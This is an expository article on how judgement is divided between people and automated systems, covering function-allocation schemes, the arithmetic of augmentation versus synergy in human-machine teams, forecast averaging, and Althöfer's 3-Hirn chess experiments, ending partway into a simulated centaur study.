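# Human-machine teaming: how judgement should be divided between people and automated systems

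## What is there to divide in a judgement?

Human-machine teaming is the sharing of a task between people and automated systems, and the study of how to share it. The subject dates from the mid-twentieth century, when engineers planning air traffic control had to decide which jobs to leave to controllers and which to give to equipment. Engineers call this problem function allocation, and it now arises in many kinds of judgement. Banks use programs to score borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A person usually keeps some part in the decision, but researchers disagree about which part that should be and whether human involvement improves the decision.

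Suppose a baker asks a bank for £40,000 to buy an oven. The bank could refuse, lend the whole sum over five years, lend half of it, or lend the whole sum if a relative guarantees the debt. Generation is producing this list of options. Evaluation is estimating how good each one is, which here means how likely the baker is to repay and what the bank would earn. Selection is picking one. Somebody then has to act on the choice by sending the contract and transferring the money.

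A person or a program can propose the options, estimate the probabilities, choose an option, or carry it out. A scoring program may estimate the chance of repayment while a loan officer does everything else. The program may instead draft four offers and leave the officer to pick one, or the officer may write the offers and the program pick the one with the highest expected return. A diagnosis can be divided in the same way, into listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms, estimating the probability of each, deciding which one to treat, and treating it.

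The quality of the final choice does not show how well each part of the decision was carried out, and research has covered the parts unevenly. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 recent studies of chess by which parts of the decision they examined. Of these, 63 examined how a move is selected and 40 how moves are evaluated, but only 12 examined how candidate moves are generated. They also point to a neural network that plays at grandmaster level without explicitly searching through future moves. The parts are therefore a way to describe and divide the work, not necessarily steps that every player, human or machine, goes through in order.

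### Older schemes for dividing the work

The field's first scheme for dividing work between people and machines was a list of eleven comparisons in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to people.

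Under the rule, the program would do the arithmetic for the baker's loan and the officer would make the judgement. But judgement is a single entry on the list, so the rule doesn't help divide it.

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list but also collects other gaps that critics have found in it. The list leaves out job satisfaction, social values and the organisation around the task. It also omits tasks that people and machines both do well or both do badly, and it fixes the division once, although work can pass back and forth. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further and rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths, because a new machine changes the work of everyone near it. Fitts's report had anticipated some of these criticisms, warning that pilots who rely on the autopilot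 may lose their skill at manual flying, and that people may not be able to watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou answer that the list is a theory rather than a design manual, and a good theory because it captures the main regularity in what engineers automate. That is fair as history, but the list is a poor guide to the present. Machine learning is inductive reasoning by computer, and recognising patterns is now among the things programs do best.

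Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a different scheme in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of operators who direct a remote underwater vehicle while its computer handles parts of the task. At the lowest of their ten levels of automation, a person does everything. At the levels above that, the computer lists options, suggests one, or acts once the person approves. At the highest, it decides and acts without asking. The scheme improved on Fitts by allowing for shared decisions, but it gives a whole system one number. No single level describes a bank where a program gathers all the data and calculates the risk but an officer sets the terms. The scale also rests on the assumption that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

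*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different level, instead of setting a single level for the whole task. A bank might automate the credit check and the payment completely, the risk analysis mostly, and the decision hardly at all. Designers should choose the levels by considering first how the automation affects the performance of the people who work with it, and then matters such as its reliability and how harmful a bad outcome would be.

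The third function does not separate generating options from selecting among them, though it matters a good deal to the officer whether she writes the offers or receives them. If the program never drafts a loan with a six-month payment holiday, an officer who may only pick from its list cannot grant one. The criteria also mostly concern how well the system works and leave out who is entitled to decide.

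More recent schemes for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, start from the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate each with the same imaginary agent, with the same abilities and tools, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan, does the reading and asks for comments. The example shows that a system's ability does not fix the division of labour, which someone has to choose.

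### Six arrangements

Most of the divisions that organisations use and researchers test are versions of six arrangements. These arrangements differ in who does which part and in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | In the bank | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine proposes, person selects | The program drafts a few offers and the officer picks one | No loan goes out |
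| Machine advises, person decides | The program recommends an answer and the officer may make any offer at all | No loan goes out |
| Formula decides, person may override | A score above a cut-off grants the loan unless the officer reverses it | The formula's decision stands |
| Machine decides and defers hard cases | The program settles the clear applications and sends the doubtful ones to the officer | Clear cases go through, doubtful ones wait |
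| Machine acts, person watches | The program grants loans and pays them out while the officer monitors it | The program goes on lending |
| Both judgements are averaged | Officer and program each estimate the risk, and a fixed rule applies to the mean | The bank has only the program's estimate |

*Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* describes a chess experiment, *3-Hirn* (German for "three-brain"), in which the person only selects. One person works with two computers running different programs. Each program proposes a move, and the person compares the two and chooses one. Teams of an amateur player and commercial software reached world-class level this way. A player who uses the programs as advisers has more freedom, because he can also make a move that neither proposed.

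Under both advice and override, the machine produces an answer and the person can depart from it. They differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An application that a busy officer never gets to stays undecided under advice, but under override the machine's answer stands, so she has in effect agreed with it. Under deferral, the machine decides some cases itself and passes the rest to the officer. Much depends on the rule that sorts them, because she never sees the applications the machine settles.

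Of these arrangements, the one in which a person watches the system leaves that person the least to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little work. These jobs are one form of human oversight, which means any arrangement in which a person can monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Several of the other arrangements also qualify, so saying that a system has human oversight doesn't specify what the human does.

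Averaging differs from the other arrangements because it combines evaluations and takes selection away from both parties. Suppose the officer estimates the baker's risk of default at 10% and the program estimates it at 20%. The mean is 15%. If the bank lends only below 12%, the baker gets no loan, although the officer alone would have approved her.

### Better than the person, or better than both

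Comparing these arrangements requires a definition of success, which is easy to get wrong. For example, suppose a bank tests its loan officers and a program on 100 old loans whose outcomes it knows. Officers working alone judge 70 correctly, the program alone judges 85 correctly, and officers who see the program's recommendation before deciding judge 80 correctly.

The team has beaten the unaided officers by ten loans. This gain over the person alone is augmentation. Yet the team has done worse than the program by five loans, so there is no synergy, which requires the team to do better than its better member working alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi write the two quantities as follows, with P for performance on whatever measure is in use:

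augmentation = P(team) − P(person)

synergy = P(team) − the larger of P(person) and P(machine)

In the bank, augmentation is 80 − 70 = 10 and synergy is 80 − 85 = −5.

A team's score can fall between those of its members. Suppose the officers departed from the program's recommendation on 15 loans. On 5 of these the program was wrong and the officers corrected it, and on the other 10 the program was right and the officers introduced an error. The team would then score 85 + 5 − 10 = 80. If the officers had corrected 9 errors and introduced 4, the team would have scored 90, and the synergy would have been +5. The team outscores the program only when the officers correct more errors than they introduce.

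A bank that measured only its officers, before and after it bought the program, would see ten more correct decisions and conclude that the partnership worked. It could not know that the program did better without them. Testing for synergy requires measuring the person, the machine and the team, and many studies do not measure all three. In the chess literature that Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed, only seven of the 84 studies examined synergy, and none of those seven concerned language models. Experiments have also found a pattern like the bank's. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled many experiments and found that help from AI improved human performance on average, but that the combination did no better on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

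Sometimes there is no sensible figure for the machine's performance alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi give the example of four elite grandmasters who solved chess positions better after studying ideas that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself. The aim was to teach people, so it is right to compare the grandmasters with their earlier selves. That comparison establishes augmentation but cannot establish synergy.

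Loose wording can hide the distinction. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations with AI systems on a five-step scale of human control taken from earlier work. The definition of the middle step, "equal partnership", includes the claim that the person and the AI together outperform either alone. This mixes how the work is shared with how well it is done. Two parties can share a task equally and still do worse than one of them would have done alone, as the bank's officers did.

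The answer also changes as machines improve. If the program judged 98 of the 100 loans correctly, the officers could correct at most 2 judgements and could spoil as many as 98. Ciancarini and Pareschi draw the same conclusion from chess, where a person who intervenes in the single decisions of a much stronger machine has fewer and fewer chances to help and just as many to do harm. They add that the person may still be useful in setting the objective, choosing the tools or handling exceptions. Low synergy at one stage of a decision therefore does not show that synergy will be low at the others.

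### Accuracy and legitimacy

So far, the only reason for involving the officer has been that the bank might make fewer mistakes. This is the argument from accuracy, which measurement can settle, at least in principle. The argument from legitimacy is that some decisions ought to involve a person whether or not the person improves them.

One reason to leave part of a judgement to people is that it depends on values. The program can estimate how many borrowers will default, but somebody has to decide how many sound borrowers the bank may turn away to avoid one bad debt. Another reason is accountability. When the bank wrongly refuses the baker, she can ask the officer for reasons and complain about the answer, and a court can hold somebody responsible. Consent matters too, since people may accept a judgement from another person that they would not accept from a program, though some may prefer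 the program. Feng and colleagues recommend keeping the user in charge of high-stakes expert work, partly because of accountability and the legal consequences of leaving people out. They also see value in people doing some tasks themselves even where an agent could do them, for instance to learn a skill.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels for AI agents, based on what a system is permitted to do rather than what it can do. At the third level, an agent carries out tasks of several steps under supervision, and people can interrupt and reverse its actions. At the fourth, people set goals and limits beforehand and no longer supervise the steps, even where the actions may be irreversible. A high test score may be a good reason to consider moving an agent to the next level, but it is not sufficient authorization for the move.

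Evidence about accuracy still bears on legitimacy, because it shows how many errors result from giving people a part in the decision. In the bank example, giving officers the last word leads to five more wrong decisions in every hundred, and some of these affect borrowers whom the program alone would have treated correctly. A bank or legislature may decide that the legitimacy is worth the extra errors. It may also look for a way to get the same legitimacy with fewer errors, for example by having people set the lending policy and hear appeals while the program decides individual cases. Evidence about accuracy can't settle whether that would satisfy a baker who wanted somebody to listen to her before the decision.

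## When can a combination do better than its better member?

A team outperforms its better member only if it corrects more of that member's errors than it introduces. How hard this is depends partly on whether the team chooses between its members' answers or blends them.

### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a bank runs two scoring programs, and on each application an officer adopts one of their two answers. Both programs are right on a share c of the applications, only the better program is right on a share a, and only the weaker program is right on a share b. On the rest both are wrong, and the officer can do nothing about it. The better program alone scores c + a. A perfect selector, who always picks the better proposal, would score c + a + b. An officer who picks correctly in a share s of the split cases scores c + s(a + b), so she beats the better program only if

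s > a / (a + b)

Let c be 0.60, a 0.20 and b 0.05. The better program scores 0.80 and a perfect selector 0.85, so selection can add at most five percentage points. The officer improves on the better program only if she is right in more than 80% of the split cases. If she is right in 70% of them, she scores 0.775, and the bank would do better using the better program alone.

The bar of 80% is exactly what she would achieve by following the better program every time. Knowing which program is better overall therefore gets her to the bar and no further. She also has to recognise particular cases in which the better program is wrong, and the bar rises as that program pulls ahead:

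| Only the better program right (a) | Only the weaker right (b) | Better program's score | Perfect selector's score | Share of splits the officer must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

This is arithmetic, and it assumes only that answers are simply right or wrong, not anything about how people think. Where some errors matter more than others, as with the moves in simulated chess teams, each case must be weighted by what is at stake. An officer who falls below the threshold can then still help if she is right in the cases with the highest stakes.

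The selector is often also one of the two advisers, as when a doctor forms an opinion and then sees the machine's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an equivalent condition for this case. If the machine is the more accurate of the two, and the doctor never abandons an answer they both gave, the pair does better than the machine alone exactly when she rightly keeps her own answer over the machine's more often than she wrongly does.

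They then looked at seven clinical studies, some of which used a simulated AI, and found synergy in three. We can use their counts to check the bar directly. Radiologists reading knee scans got 49% of the split cases right and needed 56% to beat the better member. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions got 69% right and needed 58%. In a study of spinal X-rays, the doctors abandoned an answer they shared with the AI in 26 cases, and that answer had been right in 16 of them. The team still beat its better member by nine points, because the doctors settled 86% of the split cases correctly.

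The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four studies without synergy, and less accurate in all three with it. In the four without synergy, the doctors trusted themselves too much. Radiologists in one of these studies kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one in 238 of 284 cases, but gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 21 of 223. These counts come from Campagner and colleagues, but they conflict with the team's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

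### Averaging two estimates

When the answers are numbers, a team can average them. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel, and the average can be closer to the truth than either estimate, which a team cannot achieve by choosing one of the two.

Suppose both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The errors of the better estimate have standard deviation σ₁, those of the worse one have the larger standard deviation σ₂, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the team gives the worse estimate a weight w and the better one the remaining 1 − w, the mean squared error of the result is

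(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

With w at zero this is σ₁², the error of the better estimate alone. As w rises from zero, the expression changes at a rate of 2ρσ₁σ₂ − 2σ₁², which is negative only if

ρ < σ₁ / σ₂

The worse estimate should get positive weight only if the correlation between the two estimates' errors is below the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. If the program's estimates of default risk are typically off by 5 percentage points and the officer's by 10, the officer's should get positive weight only if the correlation is below 0.5.

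A plain half-and-half average has to meet a stricter condition, because it may give the worse estimate far too much weight. It beats the better estimate only if ρ is below (3σ₁² − σ₂²) / 2σ₁σ₂. For this officer and program, this limit is −0.25, so even if their errors were uncorrelated, the bank would do better to use the program's figure than the average.

The classic example, from Bates and Granger (1969), is more favourable. It combines two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces their table, in which the two sets have mean squared errors of 196 and 188 and their simple average has 150. If the forecasts are unbiased, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. That is well below the ratio of their standard deviations, 0.98, so giving the worse forecast some weight reduces the error. The ideal weight on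 it is about 0.48, which is why the simple average worked so well. The average's errors still followed a pattern, and subtracting half of the previous month's error from each month's error lowers the mean squared error to 103.

### Why the top-scoring option is worth less than its score

Another problem arises when a program generates many options itself, scores them and puts forward the best, because the top score is partly luck.

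Suppose the bank's program drafts ten loan offers. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so do the program's errors in estimating them. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best-looking offer has an average estimate of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from error, so that offer's true value is on average only half of its estimate, about 1.09. Picking it is still much better than picking at random, which would average 0.

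Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They give a starker example in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates are unbiased, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. Their 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation figures but kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. They propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind, and pulls harder where the estimate is less reliable. In the bank's case this means halving every estimate, which corrects the expectations and leaves the ranking unchanged. When some estimates are less reliable than others, an option with a very high but unreliable estimate can drop below one with a lower but more reliable estimate.

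A second evaluator helps if her errors are independent of the first's. If the officer scores the ten offers as accurately as the program does, and the bank averages the two scores, the winning offer's true value rises from 1.09 to about 1.26. If she makes the same errors as the program, the value stays at 1.09.

More search can also help. With twenty offers and only the program's scores, the winner is worth about 1.32, though its score is about 2.64. But more search helps reliably only if the program's errors are never very large. Suppose that one offer in a thousand contains a loophole that the program misreads, which adds 10 to the offer's score and nothing to its value. A set of 100 offers seldom includes one of these, and the winner is worth about 1.6 on average. A set of 10,000 almost certainly includes several, so a misread offer wins and the average true value falls to about 1.1. An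 officer who could spot the loophole would improve the result more than any amount of extra searching.

For the same reason, a selector should be wary of comparing two programs by the scores they give their own proposals. The program with the larger error may give the higher score.

### Knowing whom to trust in which case

Formal work on people and AI, which mostly calls synergy "complementarity", has asked what a team needs to know in order to combine its members well. Average accuracy isn't enough. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds and give the person and the algorithm an average error on each kind. They assume that the team's error on each kind lies somewhere between its members' errors. Synergy is then impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It is also impossible if the person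 has the same influence on every kind. Where the algorithm is better on average, synergy requires

(H − A) × mean of w < covariance of w with (h − a) taken the other way round, that is, with (a − h)

Here H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, h and a are their errors on a given kind of case, and w is the person's influence on those cases. In words, the person must have more influence where the algorithm is weaker relative to her, by enough to make up for her larger average error.

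One example is a doctor with an average error of 0.75 and an algorithm with 0.50, working on two equally common kinds of patient record. In one version, the doctor's errors on the two kinds are 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.20 and 0.80. If the doctor's opinion gets a weight of one quarter on the first kind and three quarters on the second, the team's error is 0.45, which is better than either member's. If their strengths differ less, with errors of 1.00 and 0.50 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm, the same weights give 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. If the doctor then relies mostly on her own judgement for the kind of record where she is worse, the team's error is 0.79, which is worse than either member's.

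The result about constant influence seems to contradict Bates and Granger, whose equal average beat both forecasts. The results differ because an average of two numbers can have a smaller error than either number, which Donahue and colleagues assume never happens for any kind of case. Their result suits a person who leans towards one adviser or the other, but it understates how well averaging can work. Under the same assumption, synergy always makes the error larger for some kind of case than it was with the person alone. In the example, the error rises from 0.35 to 0.46 for the patients whom the doctor judged best.

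Following whichever member is more confident can make the team less accurate than either member alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that the same is true of every fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging and majority votes, unless the rule practically always follows the same member. This holds even when both members are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

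Following the more confident member can fail even when that member is calibrated, because calibration describes a member's record over all cases, and the record can be quite different in the cases where the two members disagree. Suppose a perfectly calibrated officer gives 100 borrowers a 95% chance of repaying, and 95 of them do. If the program predicts default, with less confidence, for exactly the five who default, then following the officer because she is more confident is wrong every time they disagree. The one exception is a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated member who gives one is never wrong. This suggests putting one member in charge and letting the other step in only for obvious mistakes.

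The theorem concerns the worst case, not how often such situations occur. It also applies only to rules that use only the probabilities. A person who can look at the application itself may know more, and a bank with records of both members' past judgements and the outcomes can learn when to trust each member. Many organisations lack such records, or replace the program before they have collected enough.

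### When both make the same mistakes

The other way Peng and colleagues identify for a combination to do better than its better member is for the errors to be independent, and the gain can be large. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. An alarm from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, alarms from both mean an 83% chance, which may justify a treatment that neither alarm would justify alone.

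The degree of independence between human and machine judgements varies a good deal. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image-recognition networks classify noisy pictures of animals and objects. After allowing for the true label, confidence correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with roughly 0.7 between two people or two networks. A mixed pair was often more accurate than two people or two networks, even when one of its members was clearly weaker. This is complementarity in the paper's sense, which is a different test from synergy. It appeared only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. A lower correlation would have allowed a larger gap in accuracy, but there would still have been a limit.

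These pairs also had an advantage over most teams, because a statistical model that had learned from pictures with known labels combined their answers, so nobody had to judge whom to believe. On the noisiest pictures, the pairs were right 64% of the time when the model used only the chosen labels, and 75% when it also used both members' confidence ratings and corrected for their habitual errors.

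Language models learn largely from what people have written, so they may share more of people's mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-5, a model from 2025, with those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. If we treat the errors as unbiased, we can apply the averaging test. GPT-5 was more accurate on ForecastBench, and the correlation is above the bar of 0.94, so the human forecasts should get no positive weight. On the survey experiments, where people were more accurate, GPT-5's predictions should get some weight because the correlation is below the bar of 0.60.

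The ForecastBench correlation should be read with caution because events nobody could foresee add to both sides' errors and push it up. The human forecasts were also poor before rescaling, with a mean squared error of 0.51, when answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Rescaling them to fit the outcomes reduced the error to 0.154, and adding GPT-5 by a cautious rule did not lower it further. On the survey experiments, rescaling halved the error and adding GPT-5 lowered it by another 3%. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to look for what people miss, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

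Their theory explains why this matters to somebody who doesn't know how good the AI is. If she knew exactly how its errors relate to hers, she could benefit from any information it adds. If she knows only that it has at least some accuracy, she can be sure of improving on her own forecast when the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The more positively they are correlated, the more accurate the AI must be relative to her. These conditions guarantee augmentation but not synergy.

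Amin and colleagues ask what happens when a person ignores the overlap altogether. A doctor reads a scan, an AI reads the same scan, and she takes its agreement as fresh evidence, so the scan counts twice. Their model measures overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has, and ability as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the errors. Suppose that what everybody knows beforehand is as precise as the doctor's own information. The thresholds then work out as follows:

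| Overlap | AI's precision relative to the doctor's | Who does best |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | below 1.55 | doctor with AI |
| 45% | above 1.55 | AI alone |
| 67% | below 0.68 | doctor alone |
| 67% | 0.68 to 1.10 | doctor with AI |
| 67% | above 1.10 | AI alone |
| above 75% | below 1 | doctor alone |
| above 75% | above 1 | AI alone |

At an overlap of 67%, a weak AI makes the doctor worse even though it gives her true information. The pair can do better than its better member only if the AI's ability falls within a narrow range, and above 75% overlap it never can. At every level of overlap, the AI eventually does better alone than the pair as it improves, provided that people keep double-counting the shared information. A doctor who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something, as long as she knew anything the AI did not. The model also holds the overlap fixed while the AI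 improves, which is reasonable if the AI gets better at using the same kinds of data, but not if it gains access to what only the doctor could see before, such as how the patient looks and moves.

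## Can a person who only chooses between computer proposals beat the computer?

In 1985 Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician and amateur chess player, began the *3-Hirn* experiments, in which a person chooses between the moves proposed by two chess computers. The person, whom Althöfer called the coordinator, must play the proposed move if the computers agree and must choose one of their two moves if they disagree.

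### A plan for machines that had none

Althöfer dreamed of writing a program that would beat the world champion, but he thought anything he wrote was unlikely to be even above average. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes what he tried instead. The chess computers of the time were good at short sequences of threats and captures, but they often made aimless moves when the opponent threatened nothing. In 1984 the Scottish master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, by keeping the position closed and waiting until such moves weakened the machine's position. Althöfer wondered how Cray Blitz would have done if somebody had given it a plan at those moments.

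Althöfer borrowed the method from architecture. A client who wants a football stadium invites designs from several architects, and a jury picks the one to build. In chess, the computers would be the architects, ideally proposing only moves without gross tactical errors. The coordinator would be the jury and pick the move that made more sense in the long run. Althöfer wanted a program to do this job eventually, but he did it himself because he did not yet know what criteria it should use.

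For the first trial, Althöfer used Mephisto II and Mephisto III, two mid-range machines that were easy to carry and proposed different moves often enough to give him choices to make. Eight club players from his district each played two games against the team, and the leaders then played two more, with prize money for the winner. The team won 7 of the 20 games and lost 13, with no draws. Althöfer habitually chose the sharper of the two moves. He also set how long the machines calculated, allowing more time in tactically difficult positions.

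For one of the lost games, against Axel Boldt, Althöfer printed both proposals for every move. The machines agreed on 12 of the 33 moves. On the other 21, he took Mephisto II's proposal 13 times and Mephisto III's 8 times. On move 25 the team could have won with a rook move, but neither machine proposed it, so he was not allowed to play it. Three moves later he chose a losing knight move over a proposal that would have left the outcome unclear. He had overlooked that Boldt could answer with a queen sacrifice, and the machines were there to prevent tactical oversights like this.

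The team won seven games and lost thirteen, a better result than either of its weak machines could have expected alone. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player rated 200 points higher should take about 76% of the points. *AEGON news 2* (Whittington, 1996), a table of Althöfer's results posted to an online forum, lists each Mephisto at 1500 and the team at 1720. To perform at 1720 while scoring 7 out of 20, the team must have faced opponents who averaged about 1830. Against them, either machine alone could have expected fewer than three points.

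Althöfer's own rating, however, was between 1900 and 1950. If he had played the games without the computers, he could have expected 12 or 13 points. The team was better than its machines but worse than Althöfer himself, so if he counts as a member, there was no synergy in 1985.

### From two proposals to two lists

A coordinator has no influence when his machines agree. Althöfer found that two programs of equal strength typically propose different moves in about 40% of positions, so they agree in the other 60%. He avoided this problem in *Double-Fritz with Boss* by using a single chess program, the commercial engine Fritz, which lists its two best moves for a human "boss" to choose between. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* dates his article on it to October 1996.

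On every move, the boss chooses between Fritz's two proposals. If he always took the first, he would play much as Fritz plays alone, so he can add something only by recognising when the second is better. An engine that must find two good moves can search more slowly than one that looks only for the best. Althöfer (1997) reported his first victory over a grandmaster in a journal article published early that year, *A Symbiosis of Man and Machine Beats Grandmaster Timoshchenko*.

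In *List-3-Hirn*, two programs each list their best few moves, and a person chooses from both lists. Using two commercial programs and choosing the moves himself, Althöfer (1998) beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 in an eight-game match. They played shuffle chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so that nobody can prepare openings. In *Re: Multi-Fritz with Boss versus IM R. Vasquez*, Althöfer (1999) explains that this suited him because ordinary chess at the top level is impossible without hard preparation. He also thought the version with two lists was much stronger than the version with a single program.

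A score of 5–3 corresponds to a lead of about 90 Elo points, but luck can easily shift a rating based on eight games by 100 points. The match is good evidence that an amateur with two programs could compete with a grandmaster under these rules. It gives little evidence of how much the amateur contributed, since neither program played Yusupov on its own.

Althöfer (2000), in *Decision Support Systems with Multiple Choice Structure*, turned the chess experiments into a general design. One or more programs propose a handful of solutions, and a controller, usually a person, makes the final choice among them but cannot substitute their own. This restriction separates these systems from centaurs, chess teams in which a person works with engines and may play any move. Althöfer and a colleague had already tried the multiple-choice design on route planning.

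A 1994 game illustrates how a person can carry out a plan without proposing any moves. At a tournament in Clodra, Althöfer was in a very bad position against the program Schach 3.0. He chose a small advance of an edge pawn on move 30 and advanced the same pawn again on move 35, which opened what he called a "secret" path to counterplay. His opponent later retreated a knight to the wrong square, and the team won. He thought most ordinary chess computers would probably have lost from that bad position, but this is his impression of one game, and the opponent's mistake helped.

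### How much did the selector add?

Whittington's table allows a rougher but broader estimate. The last column here comes from subtracting the better program's rating from the team's.

| Year | Programs' ratings | Opponents | Games | Team's rating | Gain over the better program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500, 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 1800, 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
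| 1989 | 1960, 2090 | An international master | 8 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 2230, 2260 | Masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | 240 |
| 1993 | 2250, 2260 | Players at the AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | 140 |
| 1994 | 2230, 2260 | Players at Clodra | 6 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 2450, 2390 | Grandmaster Christopher Lutz | 8 | 2525 | 75 |

From 1987 on, the team's rating is also well above Althöfer's own, so on these figures the team achieved synergy. Whittington estimated the gain at 200 to 300 points over the average of the two programs, but warned that the samples were small. Althöfer estimated it at about 200 points over the computers playing alone. Althöfer (2000) later wrote that an amateur could improve much stronger programs "by more than a class", where a class is 200 rating points.

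Weighted by the number of games each year, the average gain over the better program is about 220 points. Luck is unlikely to produce that over 93 games, but it could easily explain the differences between years. For example, the 1995 rating implies a score of about 3.5 out of 8 against Lutz. Winning one of the games it lost would have raised the team's rating by nearly 90 points, more than the whole gain for that year. It is therefore hard to tell whether the gain was already shrinking as the programs improved.

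More games of the same kind would not fix the other problems. The programs' ratings rest largely on games against other programs, while the team mostly played people, so the two scales may not match. The machines kept changing, so the rows do not measure one selector's effect on one pair of programs. The selector was always Althöfer, who had years of tournament experience and an unusual knowledge of chess computers. He also wrote and self-published the fullest account of the experiments, *13 Jahre 3-Hirn* ("13 years of 3-Hirn", 1998).

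A match between the team and one of its own programs would have been more conclusive. A German computer-chess magazine suggested one in 1998. Althöfer accepted and proposed terms, but by his account the magazine never responded. He expected List-3-Hirn to win by about 6–2, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 rating points.

In 1988 he ran one control, in which a coin chose between the proposals of two programs and this team played against each of them. The team scored 16.5 points out of 32, so switching between the programs at random neither helped nor hurt. If the same was true of his other pairs of programs, the gain came from the way he chose.

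But in the later experiments he looked at each program's numerical evaluation and expected continuation as well as its proposed move, and he still decided when to stop the search. He found that he had to test programs intensively before he could use them well. At the 1996 AEGON tournament he used two programs he had not practised with, could not interpret the evaluations of one of them, and had what he called a terrible tournament. He lacked an understanding of the programs, though his understanding of chess was presumably the same as before.

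### Knowing chess or knowing the advisers

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) separated these two kinds of knowledge in simulated teams that follow nearly the same rules as 3-Hirn. Each team has two advisers, both neural networks that pick a move without searching ahead. Maia learned from human games to play the moves people play, here at the level of a strong amateur rated 1900. Leela learned only by playing against itself. If the advisers agree, the team plays that move, and if they disagree, a selector chooses between their two moves.

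Maia, which matches more than half of the moves that people make, stands in for the person. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether it also shares human habits when it plays in a team. They found that it favours captures, checks and castling but lacks the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. No people took part, and the selectors were also programs, so the experiment measures how hard the selector's job is but does not show how well a person would do it.

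They compared three selectors:

- The expert is a version of Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. It evaluates both proposed moves and takes the one it rates higher.
- The trained selector is a neural network that began with no knowledge of chess. It sees the position but not the two proposals. During training, the game continued from both advisers' moves each time they disagreed, and the network learned whose move had led to the better result.
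- The approximate perfect selector plays the game forward from each proposal, against an exact copy of the opponent, and takes the move that turns out better.

The trained selector decides which adviser to trust in a given position without seeing the moves they propose. It is like a bank officer who reads an application and decides which of two scoring programs to believe before seeing either answer.

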